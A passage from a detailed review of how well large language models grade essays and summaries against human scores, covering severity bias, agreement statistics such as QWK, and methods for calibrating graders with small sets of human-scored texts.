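Li and colleagues published the broadest survey of the evidence in December 2025. They looked for English-language studies from January 2022 to August 2025, published or unpublished, that used an LLM to score essays and reported at least one figure for agreement with human scores. They found 309 records, removed duplicates, read 106 papers in full and kept 65 studies.

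The results varied widely, with QWK from 0.00 to 0.97 and correlations from 0.05 to 0.91. Most studies reported QWK above 0.30, but many of the values were below the usual minimum of 0.70. Li and colleagues concluded that the evidence so far can't establish whether LLMs agree with people well enough to grade essays.

Results also varied widely within single studies. Lee and colleagues (2024), for example, got QWKs from 0.03 to 0.59 with different combinations of models, prompts and datasets. Across studies, Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, that detailed rubrics and example essays seemed to help, and that agreement tended to be higher on standard datasets such as ASAP than on small classroom collections. They did not test these patterns systematically.

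The range doesn't describe uncalibrated graders alone. Li and colleagues had planned to record whether each study fine-tuned its model (trained it further on scored essays), but gave up because the papers were often unclear, so some of the highest figures may come from fine-tuned graders. Some studies also reported only their best result. The models are now old, with 32 of the studies using GPT-4 and 22 using GPT-3.5.

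A very high figure can also result from how researchers calculate it. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three LLMs on 14 sets of student responses. On 1,298 texts from the original ASAP, GPT-4o-mini had a QWK between 0.915 and 0.954 with all six prompts. The same model's QWK was as low as 0.10 on ASAP++, even though those essays come from the same corpus.

Pooling the eight prompts of the original ASAP inflates QWK because their scales differ so much. This is a likelier explanation for Seuti and Ray Choudhury's high QWK on the dataset than their own, that it is the most predictable of their essay datasets. It also fits another of their results. When the example essays in Llama 4 Scout's instructions came from ASAP 2.0, which has a single six-point scale, the model's QWK on the original ASAP fell by 96%. The model may have started giving scores out of 6 to stories marked out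 of 60.

### Five open models on three corpora

Kucia and colleagues held the procedure constant and varied the model, the prompt and the corpus. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS (2025) on ASAP 2.0, DREsS and ELLIPSE. ELLIPSE contains 6,482 essays by learners of English, with separate human scores for six traits, each from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

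The table gives each model's QWK, with its severity bias in brackets. "Short" is the prompt with only the scale and trait names, and "full" is the one with the rubric. The figures for ELLIPSE and DREsS are averages over their traits.

| Model | ASAP 2.0, short | ASAP 2.0, full | ELLIPSE, short | ELLIPSE, full | DREsS, short | DREsS, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 (−0.39) | 0.601 (−0.05) | 0.321 (−0.66) | 0.235 (−0.83) | 0.414 (−0.19) | 0.394 (−0.34) |
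| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 (−0.62) | 0.592 (−0.34) | 0.201 (−1.06) | 0.214 (−1.04) | 0.371 (−0.39) | 0.342 (−0.60) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 (−0.66) | 0.463 (−0.44) | 0.184 (−1.04) | 0.173 (−1.16) | 0.267 (−0.64) | 0.216 (−0.85) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.117 (−1.47) | 0.299 (−0.68) | 0.070 (−1.57) | 0.100 (−1.49) | 0.091 (−1.33) | 0.074 (−1.49) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.137 (−1.45) | 0.261 (−1.11) | 0.078 (−1.39) | 0.078 (−1.27) | 0.123 (−1.11) | 0.100 (−1.29) |

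All 30 biases are negative, so every model was harsher than the human raters on average. Larger or newer models were not necessarily closer to the human scores. The 70B Llama beat the 405B version in every column, and the GPT-OSS models came last despite being a year newer.

With the short prompt, GPT-OSS 120B scored ASAP 2.0 essays an average of 1.47 points lower than the human graders did. The human average is about 2.9, so the model's average was about 1.5 on a scale that starts at 1. With that bias, even a grader that ranked essays fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6 and the same spread of scores as the humans, would have a QWK of only 0.29. Kucia and colleagues don't report the spread of this model's scores, so we can't tell from its QWK of 0.117 how well it ranked the essays.

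The full rubric raised QWK on ASAP 2.0 for all five models and lowered it on DREsS for all five. On ELLIPSE, it lowered QWK for two models, raised it for two and left one unchanged. Kucia and colleagues conclude that concise prompts generally work better for trait scoring. That is true of their best model, but for the other models the evidence comes mainly from DREsS, whose published rubric describes only excellent work.

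Even the best results look modest on other error measures. With the full rubric, Llama 3.1 70B gave 47% of ASAP 2.0 essays exactly the human score and missed by 0.60 points on average. Giving every essay in the official training set a 3 would match 36% of the human scores and miss by 0.78 points on average. With the short prompt, the model missed by 0.73 points on average, which is hardly better than giving every essay a 3.

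The 17.4% exact agreement reported for the short prompt is hard to interpret. If every score were a whole number, the other 82.6% would each be off by at least one point, and the average error would be at least 0.83. The reported average error is smaller than that, so unless one of the two figures is a mistake, the model must have given some fractional scores despite instructions not to. The increase from 17% to 47% may therefore partly reflect more whole-number scores rather than better judgement.

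### What the full rubric changed

For Llama 3.1 70B, Kucia and colleagues also report the spread of scores for each trait. That is enough to work out roughly how well the model ranked the essays, by solving the QWK formula for the correlation:

correlation = QWK × (human variance + grader variance + bias²) ÷ (2 × human SD × grader SD)

On ASAP 2.0, the human scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.01. The model's scores have an SD of 0.72 with the short prompt and 0.91 with the full rubric.

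- Short prompt: 0.533 × (1.01² + 0.72² + 0.39²) ÷ (2 × 1.01 × 0.72) = 0.62
- Full rubric: 0.601 × (1.01² + 0.91² + 0.05²) ÷ (2 × 1.01 × 0.91) = 0.61

The rubric raised QWK by 0.07 but left the correlation almost unchanged. It made the model less harsh and had it use more of the scale, but didn't make it better at telling stronger essays from weaker ones. The reduced harshness mattered most, since removing that bias from the short prompt's scores would raise their QWK from 0.53 to about 0.59, and widening their spread to match the full prompt's would add another 0.03.

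The same calculation for the other traits gives similar results.

| Corpus and trait | QWK, short | QWK, full | Bias, short | Bias, full | Implied correlation, short | Implied correlation, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.566 | 0.412 | −0.12 | −0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | 0.414 | 0.265 | −0.48 | −0.73 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
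| ELLIPSE, vocabulary | 0.278 | 0.236 | −0.55 | −0.67 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| ELLIPSE, phraseology | 0.247 | 0.132 | −0.74 | −1.07 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| ELLIPSE, conventions | 0.219 | 0.200 | −1.05 | −1.03 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.203 | 0.163 | −1.04 | −0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DREsS, content | 0.391 | 0.407 | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| DREsS, organisation | 0.393 | 0.362 | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
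| DREsS, language | 0.458 | 0.414 | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

These correlations are approximate because the published figures are averages over two parts of each corpus, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are not meaningful. If the model's bias differed between the parts, the true correlations would be somewhat higher. This matters most for DREsS, whose two parts are very different.

Even so, on most traits the full rubric made the model stricter without making it much worse at ranking essays. On cohesion, QWK fell from 0.57 to 0.41 while the correlation stayed at about 0.6. Syntax is the only trait where the correlation changed by more than 0.03. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long instructions interfered with one another, but that should have made the model worse at ranking essays.

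Low QWKs in this table also have different causes. The model's QWK is 0.20 for grammar on ELLIPSE and 0.39 for content on DREsS, yet it ranked essays somewhat better on grammar. Removing its bias would raise the QWK to about 0.49 for grammar but only to about 0.40 for content. A researcher who looked only at QWK would wrongly conclude that the model was much worse at judging grammar.

### Harshness and narrow scores

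Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar and conventions about a point lower than the human raters did, on a scale four points wide. With the short prompt, it was almost as lenient as they were on cohesion. Kucia and colleagues think the model grades mainly on formal correctness, while people forgive errors as long as the meaning is clear. They note that their prompts left out the writer's age, level and first language. Without these details, the model may have graded learners by the standard of an educated native speaker. Adding a sentence about the writers to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

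Harshness is common in other studies too. Baumartz and colleagues cite work by Stasuik in which commercial and locally run models often graded English essays lower than human raters did. But according to Seuti and Ray Choudhury, Seßler and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, Gemini and Claude overrated middling essays. A developer therefore can't assume that a new grader will be harsh, or how harsh it will be.

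Llama 3.1 70B's scores were also less spread out than the human scores on every trait with both prompts. On grammar with the full rubric, their standard deviation was only about half as large. Kucia and colleagues give this as a plausible reason why agreement can be low even when the bias is small.

The formula suggests that compression explains little of the low agreement. On DREsS content, the short prompt produced scores with a standard deviation of 0.70, compared with 0.99 for the instructors. Stretching the scores to match the instructors' spread would raise QWK only from 0.39 to 0.42. The low agreement comes mainly from the weak correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.42 and doesn't change with stretching.

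Stretching the model's scores would also make the errors larger. With a correlation that low, squared error is smallest when the model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.42. They were already more spread out than that, though less spread out than the instructors' scores.

### Prompted and trained graders on the original ASAP

*Beyond Score Prediction*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Alibaba Cloud, reports results for several models released that year. It compares graders that only received a prompt with graders trained on human scores. QWK is averaged over the eight ASAP essay prompts instead of being calculated on the pooled essays.

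Their trained grader started as Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. In the supervised version, the model learned to output the reference score directly. In the reinforcement learning version, it wrote eight responses to each essay, each with feedback followed by a score. Each response lost reward in proportion to how far its score was from the reference score, measured as a share of that prompt's scale. Training made the higher-reward responses more likely. The final version also earned reward for good feedback.

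The first four rows of the table show results from earlier papers, with each paper's publication year. The other rows show the researchers' own results.

| Grader | Set-up | Average QWK |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2024) | Rubric and one example | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 (2025) | Rubric | 0.415 |
| GPT-4 (2025) | A few examples | 0.474 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | Prompt only | 0.452 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Prompt only | 0.430 |
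| Qwen3.7-Max (2026) | Prompt only | 0.446 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Rubric and role instructions | 0.562 (one of five test splits) |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | Before training | 0.334 (one of five test splits) |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | Supervised training | 0.784 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | Reinforcement learning | 0.803 |

Training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's agreement with the human scores from well below GPT-5.5's to far above it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max did no better than Llama 3 8B, a small model from two years earlier. The prompts differed between studies, so these results aren't a fair comparison of the models, but they do suggest that general ability isn't the main limit on these graders. Even a very capable model can't learn from the rubric how strictly a particular group of raters applied the criteria in 2012, or how the organisers combined two ratings into one.

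The gap varies greatly between prompts. On prompt 1, about computers, and prompt 7, which asked for stories about patience, no prompted grader got a QWK above 0.29, while the reinforcement learning model reached 0.84 and 0.85. The median commercial engine of 2012, also trained on human scores, reached 0.78 and 0.77 on those prompts. The prompted graders did best on prompt 6, about docking airships, with QWKs from 0.53 to 0.73. Raters scored responses to that prompt against a list of acceptable obstacles, so its rubric contains much more of the information needed for grading.

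Some of the gap comes from severity, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max both scored essays too low. The researchers asked each model, before it settled on a score, why the essay shouldn't get one point less and why it shouldn't get one point more. This raised DeepSeek's average QWK from 0.430 to 0.462 and Qwen's from 0.446 to 0.473. Asking only why the essay shouldn't get a lower score raised them more, to 0.471 and 0.506. The gain probably came largely from pushing the scores up, because asking both questions should have worked at least as well if they had mainly helped the models tell adjacent levels apart.

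Severity can't explain the whole gap, at least on ASAP 2.0. The models that Ormerod and Kehat trained on that corpus had QWKs of at least 0.78, so their correlations with the human scores were at least that high. Llama 3.1 70B had an implied correlation of about 0.61. Even if its severity and spread were perfectly corrected, it would still agree with the human scores much less than the trained models did. The trained models had also learned which essays these raters preferred.

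When the Alibaba researchers trained their grader with a reward only for accurate scores, its feedback got worse. They had GPT-5.5 check the feedback against 166 yes-or-no criteria, and the share of criteria it met fell from 70% to 56%, while QWK on the same test split rose from 0.33 to 0.80. Adding a reward for good feedback raised the share to 84%, about the same as for GPT-5.5's own feedback, without reducing agreement. It also doubled the training time, to about 160 hours for each of the five splits.

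Results on the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, show a similar gap. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Mizumoto and Eguchi, in which GPT-3 scored 12,100 TOEFL essays from a prompt alone and reached a QWK of 0.388. Wang and Gayed later fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on TOEFL essays, and their best version reached 0.78, well above GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fine-tuning. They used only 480 essays on two prompts, so the 0.78 is less certain than the ASAP results.

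Choosing a prompt by its agreement with human scores is also a mild form of fitting. Baumartz and colleagues tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 open models, and their good results on replacing a human rater come from the best combination for each criterion. With so many attempts, some will match a small set of ratings partly by luck. A school that wrote one prompt and used it without checking should expect worse results.

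### Uncalibrated scores on SummHF

There is much less evidence on how closely graders match SummHF's seven-point ratings. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) tested 11 small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on these ratings in November 2026. The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Mistral families. Each read a text and its summary and gave the summary an overall score from 1 to 7.

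Shin and Sala report that the average of the 11 models' scores missed the human rating by 1.45 points on average, and the most common of the 11 scores missed by 1.43. These combined scores were apparently no more accurate than giving every summary the average human rating. That would miss by about 1.39 points if the ratings were roughly bell-shaped and as spread out as those in the sample that Hong and colleagues used, which have a standard deviation of 1.74.

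The models could still have ranked the summaries reasonably well, because a panel that ranks well but scores consistently too high or too low would also have large errors. Shin and Sala don't report the panel's bias or its QWK on these ratings. They rewrote some of the texts to change surface features such as length and formatting, then gave less weight to models whose scores changed. This reduced the average error to 1.35 points, although they used some human ratings to choose the rewrites and settings.

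The set-up may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Shin and Sala wrote their own rubric instead of using the one OpenAI gave its labelers. In theirs, a 4 is "mostly correct but notable gaps", while OpenAI's 4 is an okay summary that could be significantly better. They also sent the prompts as plain text for the models to continue, without the chat format that several of them were trained on. Larger models with the original rubric might do much better. Hong and colleagues reached a QWK of 0.46 on SummHF, but their grader was calibrated, so the result doesn't show how well an uncalibrated one would do.

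## Fitting a grader to the human scale with a small set of scored texts

A calibration subset of a few dozen texts can be enough to correct a grader's harshness without retraining the model. Of the several ways to fit the correction, the one that produces the highest QWK doesn't produce the smallest errors.

### Shifting, regression and matching

The simplest correction is a shift, in which the researcher measures the grader's severity bias on the calibration subset and subtracts it from every new score. This doesn't change the spread of the scores or their correlation with the human scores.

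Regression also changes the spread. The researcher finds the straight line that predicts the human scores from the grader's scores with the smallest average squared error, then replaces each grader score with the line's prediction. The predictions are less spread out than the human scores. If the correlation between the grader's scores and the human scores is r, the standard deviation of the predictions is r times that of the human scores.

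Distribution matching gives the grader's scores the same distribution as the human scores. Suppose the calibration subset is 200 ASAP 2.0 essays with the usual mix of human scores: 14 essays scored 1, 55 scored 2, 73 scored 3, 45 scored 4, 11 scored 5 and two scored 6. The researcher sorts the essays by the grader's score and sets cut-offs so that the lowest 14 get a 1, the next 55 get a 2, and so on up to the top two, which get a 6. The researcher then applies the same cut-offs to new essays. Testing organisations have long used this technique to put two versions of an exam on one scale.

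The QWK formula shows what regression and matching can achieve. Let σ² be the variance of the human scores, and assume that the calibration subset is large enough to estimate everything accurately. After regression, the grader's scores have a variance of r²σ² and a covariance with the human scores of r²σ². After matching, the variance is σ² and the covariance is rσ². (Matching can also change r slightly, which these formulas ignore.) Both methods make the means equal, so

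Regression: QWK = 2r²σ² ÷ (σ² + r²σ²) = 2r² ÷ (1 + r²)

Matching: QWK = 2rσ² ÷ (σ² + σ²) = r

The average squared error is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

Regression: σ² + r²σ² − 2r²σ² = (1 − r²)σ²

Matching: σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2(1 − r)σ²

| Correlation | QWK, regression | QWK, matching | Squared error, regression | Squared error, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.84σ² | 1.20σ² |
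| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.64σ² | 0.80σ² |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.36σ² | 0.40σ² |

Matching the grader's mean and standard deviation to those of the human scores always gives a higher QWK than least-squares regression, but also a larger squared error. At a correlation of 0.6, it raises QWK from 0.53 to 0.60 and makes the squared error a quarter larger. Giving every text the average human score produces a mean squared error of σ², the variance of the human scores. When the correlation is below 0.5, matched scores have a larger error than this, even though their QWK can be well above 0.

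The difference is large for a real grader, Llama 3.1 70B scoring ASAP 2.0 essays with the short prompt. The bias, spread and implied correlation of its scores are enough to estimate the effect of each correction.

| Correction | QWK | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.79 |
| Shift | 0.586 | 0.64 |
| Regression | 0.555 | 0.63 |
| Matching | 0.620 | 0.78 |

The shift achieves nearly all of the possible reduction in error. Matching produces the best QWK, but its errors are almost as large as those of the uncorrected scores.

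The same thing happened with newer models and real marks. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on the usual 0 to 100 scale. They fitted two corrections on 153 assignments and tested them on the other 608. One correction shifted the marks, and the other also stretched them to match the human spread. Stretching raised QWK by 0.032 but increased the average miss by 0.87 marks.

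Regression almost eliminates extreme scores. With a correlation of 0.6 on ASAP 2.0, it would give a 5 to about one essay in 200 and a 6 to almost none, whereas the human raters gave a 5 or 6 to about one in 15. A school that awards prizes for top scores couldn't use it. Matching restores the right number of top scores, but many of them go to the wrong essays. Matching also leaves weak essays overrated. At the same correlation, essays that people scored two standard deviations below average would get matched scores only 1.2 standard deviations below average.

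Isotonic regression is more flexible than linear regression because it can fit any curve that never goes down. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three LLMs graded diagnoses on a five-point scale and were stricter than a panel of experts. The paper used mainly 300 of the panel's scores to fit a separate curve for each LLM and each type of score. This removed the average bias but compressed the range. The paper attributes the compression to the ceiling at 5, since raising every score leaves less room at the top. The ceiling is probably part of the reason, but isotonic regression minimises squared error, so it would compress an imperfect grader's scores even without a ceiling.

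None of these corrections can reverse the order of two texts. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets with five-point scales, using four LLM graders. Fourteen of the methods significantly improved on the raw scores, but the median Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

Subasic and colleagues ranked a version of distribution matching first overall, partly because of how they measured success. One of their measures was earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the grader's scores would have to move along the scale to reproduce the human distribution. Distribution matching minimises this directly. They reasonably chose the measure because a low average error can hide that a grader gives nearly everything a middling score. But a grader that assigned the right number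 of each score to texts at random would have a distance of zero, so the measure is only useful alongside one that compares the grader's scores with the human scores text by text.

### How RULERS works

A correction can change the order of the texts if it uses more than one measurement of each text. RULERS, the method Hong and colleagues used to grade the Cowboys essay, does this. It has three stages, and only the last is fitted to human scores.

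In the first stage, an LLM writes the checklist from the rubric. The program then locks it so that the grader applies the same items to every essay in a run. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat this stage three times for each dataset and found almost no items that the rubric didn't support. The checklists still differed between runs. For SummHF, the number of items that called for a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2, so another run would probably produce a rather different checklist.

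In the second stage, the grader rates each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and quotes evidence from the text. The Cowboys essay got a 2 for stating a clear position and a 1 for control of spelling and grammar, with "oppurtunity of a lifetime" as evidence. A program checks that each quotation appears in the sentence the grader cited. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show that the quotation justifies the rating.

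The program then converts the ratings into trait scores. For example, ratings of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 on five items add up to 6 out of a possible 10. That is six-tenths of the way up the 1-to-6 scale, so the trait score is 4.

The third stage fits these results to the human scores of 200 texts. For the Cowboys essay, the fit uses eight numbers:

- the four trait scores, which are 4, 4, 3 and 3
- the logarithm of the essay's length, which is 7.74
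- the grader's confidence, 0.85, and its uncertainty, 0.15
- an indicator for ties, which is 0

A regression predicts the human score from these numbers, their squares and the products of every pair, 44 terms in all. With so many terms and only 200 texts, ordinary regression could easily fit noise in the data, so Hong and colleagues use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights to limit the influence of any one term. They then adjust the predictions to match the distribution of the 200 human scores and round each one to the nearest score on the scale.

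### Results with and without calibration

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other ways of using the same model:

- Direct scoring gives the model the rubric and asks for one score.
- Multi-Trait Specialization (MTS) scores each trait separately and combines the results.
- AutoScore extracts the relevant parts of the text before scoring it.
- CheckEval asks a list of questions and adds up the answers.

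The four baselines used no human scores in the main comparison, while RULERS used 200, so a large advantage for RULERS was expected. Hong and colleagues therefore also applied the third-stage fit to them. These are the QWKs with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Corpus | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | Best calibrated baseline | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 (CheckEval) | 0.708 |
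| SummHF | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 (CheckEval) | 0.398 |
| DREsS | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.345 (direct scoring) | 0.529 |

Calibrating direct scoring closed about a third of its gap to RULERS on ASAP 2.0 and DREsS, and just over half on SummHF. On SummHF, RULERS leads calibrated CheckEval by 0.009, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so the data don't show which method is better.

The SummHF result is also poor in absolute terms. If the matching worked as intended, a QWK of 0.398 implies a correlation of about 0.4 and a typical error of about 1.9 points on the seven-point scale. Giving every summary the average rating would produce a smaller typical error of 1.74 points.

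The results for all four models on SummHF, without calibration of the baselines, include two cases where RULERS loses.

| Model | Direct scoring | MTS | AutoScore | CheckEval | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3275 | 0.0886 | 0.0660 | 0.2739 | 0.3984 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1665 | 0.0884 | 0.3358 | 0.3278 | 0.4153 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1205 | 0.1625 | 0.0419 | 0.2594 | 0.2060 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4258 | 0.1625 | 0.0419 | 0.4606 | 0.4454 |

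CheckEval beat RULERS with both Llama models, although it used no human scores. With the 70B model, the difference is well within the standard errors. The highest QWK on SummHF in the main comparison, 0.46, came from an uncalibrated grader.

The two Llama rows also have identical QWK values for MTS and for AutoScore, to four decimal places. Two models of such different sizes would be very unlikely to produce the same QWK on 1,038 summaries with one method, let alone two. The published standard errors differ slightly between the rows, as they would if someone had run the random resampling twice on the same scores. Most likely, one model's output ended up in both rows. The direct scoring, CheckEval and RULERS columns don't have this problem, but the MTS and AutoScore figures for the Llama models should not be used until Hong and colleagues have checked them.

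The AutoScore baseline may also be weaker than the method it represents. *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, tested the original method on essays and short answers from the ASAP competitions. In that version, the model that assigns the score receives the extracted evidence, the full response and the rubric. An earlier version of the RULERS paper describes a baseline that scores from the extracted evidence alone, so anything the extraction missed couldn't affect the score.

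On ASAP 2.0, RULERS had the highest QWK with every model, and its score varied little between them, from 0.683 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.718 with the 70B version. Direct scoring ranged from 0.197 to 0.480. Hong and colleagues credit the combination of the locked checklist, the quoted evidence and the calibration. However, the results would look much the same if the fitted calibration accounted for most of the improvement and the model's judgements mattered little. With GPT-4o-mini, RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per essay, compared with 1,400 for direct scoring.

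### Whether calibration explains the gain

Hong and colleagues argue that calibration alone doesn't explain RULERS' success, because RULERS still beat the baselines after the baselines were given the same calibration. The earlier version of their paper also reports tests of the method with parts removed, again using GPT-4o-mini.

| Version of RULERS | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
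| Complete | 0.728 | 0.337 | 0.521 |
| Without the locked checklist | 0.699 | 0.314 | 0.481 |
| Without checking the evidence | 0.690 | 0.328 | 0.470 |
| Without the fitted stage | 0.264 | 0.281 | 0.356 |

Removing the fitted stage hurt performance by far the most. On ASAP 2.0, RULERS did much worse without it than plain direct scoring. Removing either of the other parts lowered performance by 0.01 to 0.05. Those differences are hard to interpret because the ASAP 2.0 ablations in the current version of the paper have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06. The main ASAP 2.0 results have standard errors of about 0.006, so the ablations probably used only around a hundred essays.

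The large drop has two possible causes, because the fitted stage both puts the scores on the human scale and sets the weight of each of the eight numbers. Subasic and colleagues cite the drop as evidence of how much calibration matters, but most of the methods they compare only rescale a single score. The fitted stage in RULERS can also improve the ranking, for example by giving evidence more weight than spelling if the human raters did.

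For each calibrated baseline, Hong and colleagues fitted only the final score and its square, compared with 44 terms for RULERS. MTS and CheckEval also produce several judgements per text, but the fit did not use them separately. One of the eight numbers that RULERS uses is length, which can be measured without an LLM, and word count alone has a correlation of 0.71 with the human scores on ASAP 2.0.

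A baseline that gives only whole-number scores has a further disadvantage in matching. If direct scoring gives 90 of the 200 essays a 3, no cut-off can separate them, so all 90 must get the same new score. RULERS predicts scores to many decimal places, so cut-offs can divide them almost anywhere. Subasic and colleagues describe a form of matching that uses the probability the model assigns to each possible score, which would give direct scoring a finer scale with little extra computation.

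Three additional tests would separate the effect of the checklist from that of the richer fit:

- Fit the separate MTS trait scores and the separate CheckEval answers, together with length and confidence, in the same way as the RULERS signals.
- Fit direct scoring together with length.
- Reduce RULERS to the average of its trait scores and fit only that.

The checklist would explain the improvement if the last version still scored about 0.7 on ASAP 2.0, but not if direct scoring with length also came close to 0.7. Without these tests, the comparison shows that the full method works better on ASAP 2.0 and DREsS than calibrating a single score, but not that checklists and quotations are the reason.

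The DREsS result is also weaker if the 200 calibration texts came from the 1,979 test essays. Any overlap would help RULERS more than the baselines, because a fit with 44 terms can adapt to individual essays much better than a fit with two.

Hong and colleagues also present graphs showing that the RULERS scores are distributed much like the human scores. In the earlier version of the paper, they treat this as confirmation that the high QWKs reflect "genuine adherence to human standards rather than safe guessing". The graphs can't confirm that, because the third stage would make the two distributions similar even if the trait scores were random numbers.

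### How many scored texts a fit needs

Hong and colleagues repeated the calibration with subsets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 texts. The table shows the QWKs that RULERS and the two strongest calibrated baselines reached with GPT-4o-mini.

| Corpus and grader | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, direct scoring | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.541 |
| ASAP 2.0, CheckEval | 0.546 | 0.545 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
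| ASAP 2.0, RULERS | 0.693 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 0.708 |
| SummHF, direct scoring | 0.362 | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.366 |
| SummHF, CheckEval | 0.324 | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.389 |
| SummHF, RULERS | 0.281 | 0.339 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| DREsS, direct scoring | 0.286 | 0.344 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| DREsS, CheckEval | 0.312 | 0.329 | 0.312 | 0.328 |
| DREsS, RULERS | 0.462 | 0.498 | 0.519 | 0.529 |

On ASAP 2.0, 50 texts were enough for direct scoring. The fit only has to map six possible scores to new ones, and it apparently produced the same mapping every time. QWK also isn't very sensitive to small errors in the fit. If the correlation is 0.62 and the fit gets the mean wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation, QWK falls from 0.620 to 0.617.

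RULERS has more to estimate than calibrated direct scoring and benefits more from additional scored texts. On SummHF, it did worse with 50 or 100 texts, and its QWK was still rising at 200.

Fitting a grader can require more human-scored texts than the calibration subset contains. The published code, LabRAI's *Rulers*, has settings for checklist length and ridge penalty strength, and the instructions recommend tuning both on a validation set. The validation texts also need human scores and can't come from the held-out set.

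### How many texts it takes to detect a bias

A researcher who only wants to shift the grader's scores needs only an estimate of its bias. Kucia and colleagues calculated how many essays it takes to detect a bias. For each combination of model, prompt, trait and part of the corpus, they began with five essays and drew 10,000 random resamples to get a 95% interval for the average bias. If the interval included zero, they added five more essays and recalculated it.

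They detected a bias in 198 of 200 combinations, usually with 10 essays or fewer. Small biases took far more essays to detect. For Llama 3.1 70B on ASAP 2.0, 20 essays were enough to detect the short prompt's bias of −0.39, but detecting the full rubric's bias of −0.05 took 515 essays from the official test set and 1,460 from the training set.

A simple formula gives similar numbers. The average of N differences has a standard error of SD ÷ √N, where SD is the standard deviation of the differences between the grader's scores and the human scores. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it just excludes zero when

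N = (1.96 × SD ÷ bias)²

The published figures imply an SD of about 0.80 with the short prompt and 0.86 with the full rubric.

- Short prompt: (1.96 × 0.80 ÷ 0.39)² ≈ 16 essays
- Full rubric: (1.96 × 0.86 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,140 essays

The first result is close to 20, and the second falls between 515 and 1,460. The −0.05 is an average over the whole corpus, and biases of about −0.07 in the test set and −0.04 in the training set would explain most of the difference between those two figures.

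These numbers are too small for planning a study. With the N from the formula, a researcher has about a 50% chance of detecting the bias, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. An 80% chance requires about twice as many essays.

Kucia and colleagues' procedure also tends to stop too early. Each test has about a 5% chance of finding a bias where none exists. Repeating the test after every five essays raises the overall risk of a false detection to about 19% with ten equally spaced tests and about 37% with a hundred. Very small samples make this worse. If the first five differences all have the same sign, those in every resample will too, so the interval must exclude zero. This would happen one time in 16 with an unbiased grader whose errors are equally likely to be too high or too low.

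Most of the detected biases are real, since they also appear in tests on the full data. But many of the minimum sample sizes are probably too low. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the sample size in advance or by using a statistical method designed for repeated testing.

Detecting a bias is also easier than measuring it well enough to correct it. With 20 essays, the 95% interval around the short prompt's bias of −0.39 runs from about −0.74 to −0.04. Subtracting the estimated bias from the scores removes the bias but adds the estimate's error, so it reduces the average squared error only when the number of scored essays is greater than (SD ÷ bias)². That threshold is about four essays for the short prompt and about 300 for the full rubric. A school that used the full rubric and had 50 scored essays would, on average, have slightly less error if it left the scores unchanged.

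### Choosing the texts

A calibration subset for matching should have the same mix of scores as the texts the grader will score later. A random sample has the same mix on average, but top scores are so rare in ASAP 2.0 that about two essays out of 200 would determine the cut-off for a 6. A random sample of 50 essays has nearly a two in three chance of containing no 6s, in which case the matched grader can never give one.

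Corsi and colleagues had a similar problem. Their corpus contained five Third-class assignments (marks from 40 to 49) from Cambridge, and all five fell by chance in the test set. Their corrections therefore used no information about how the models mark weak work at Cambridge.

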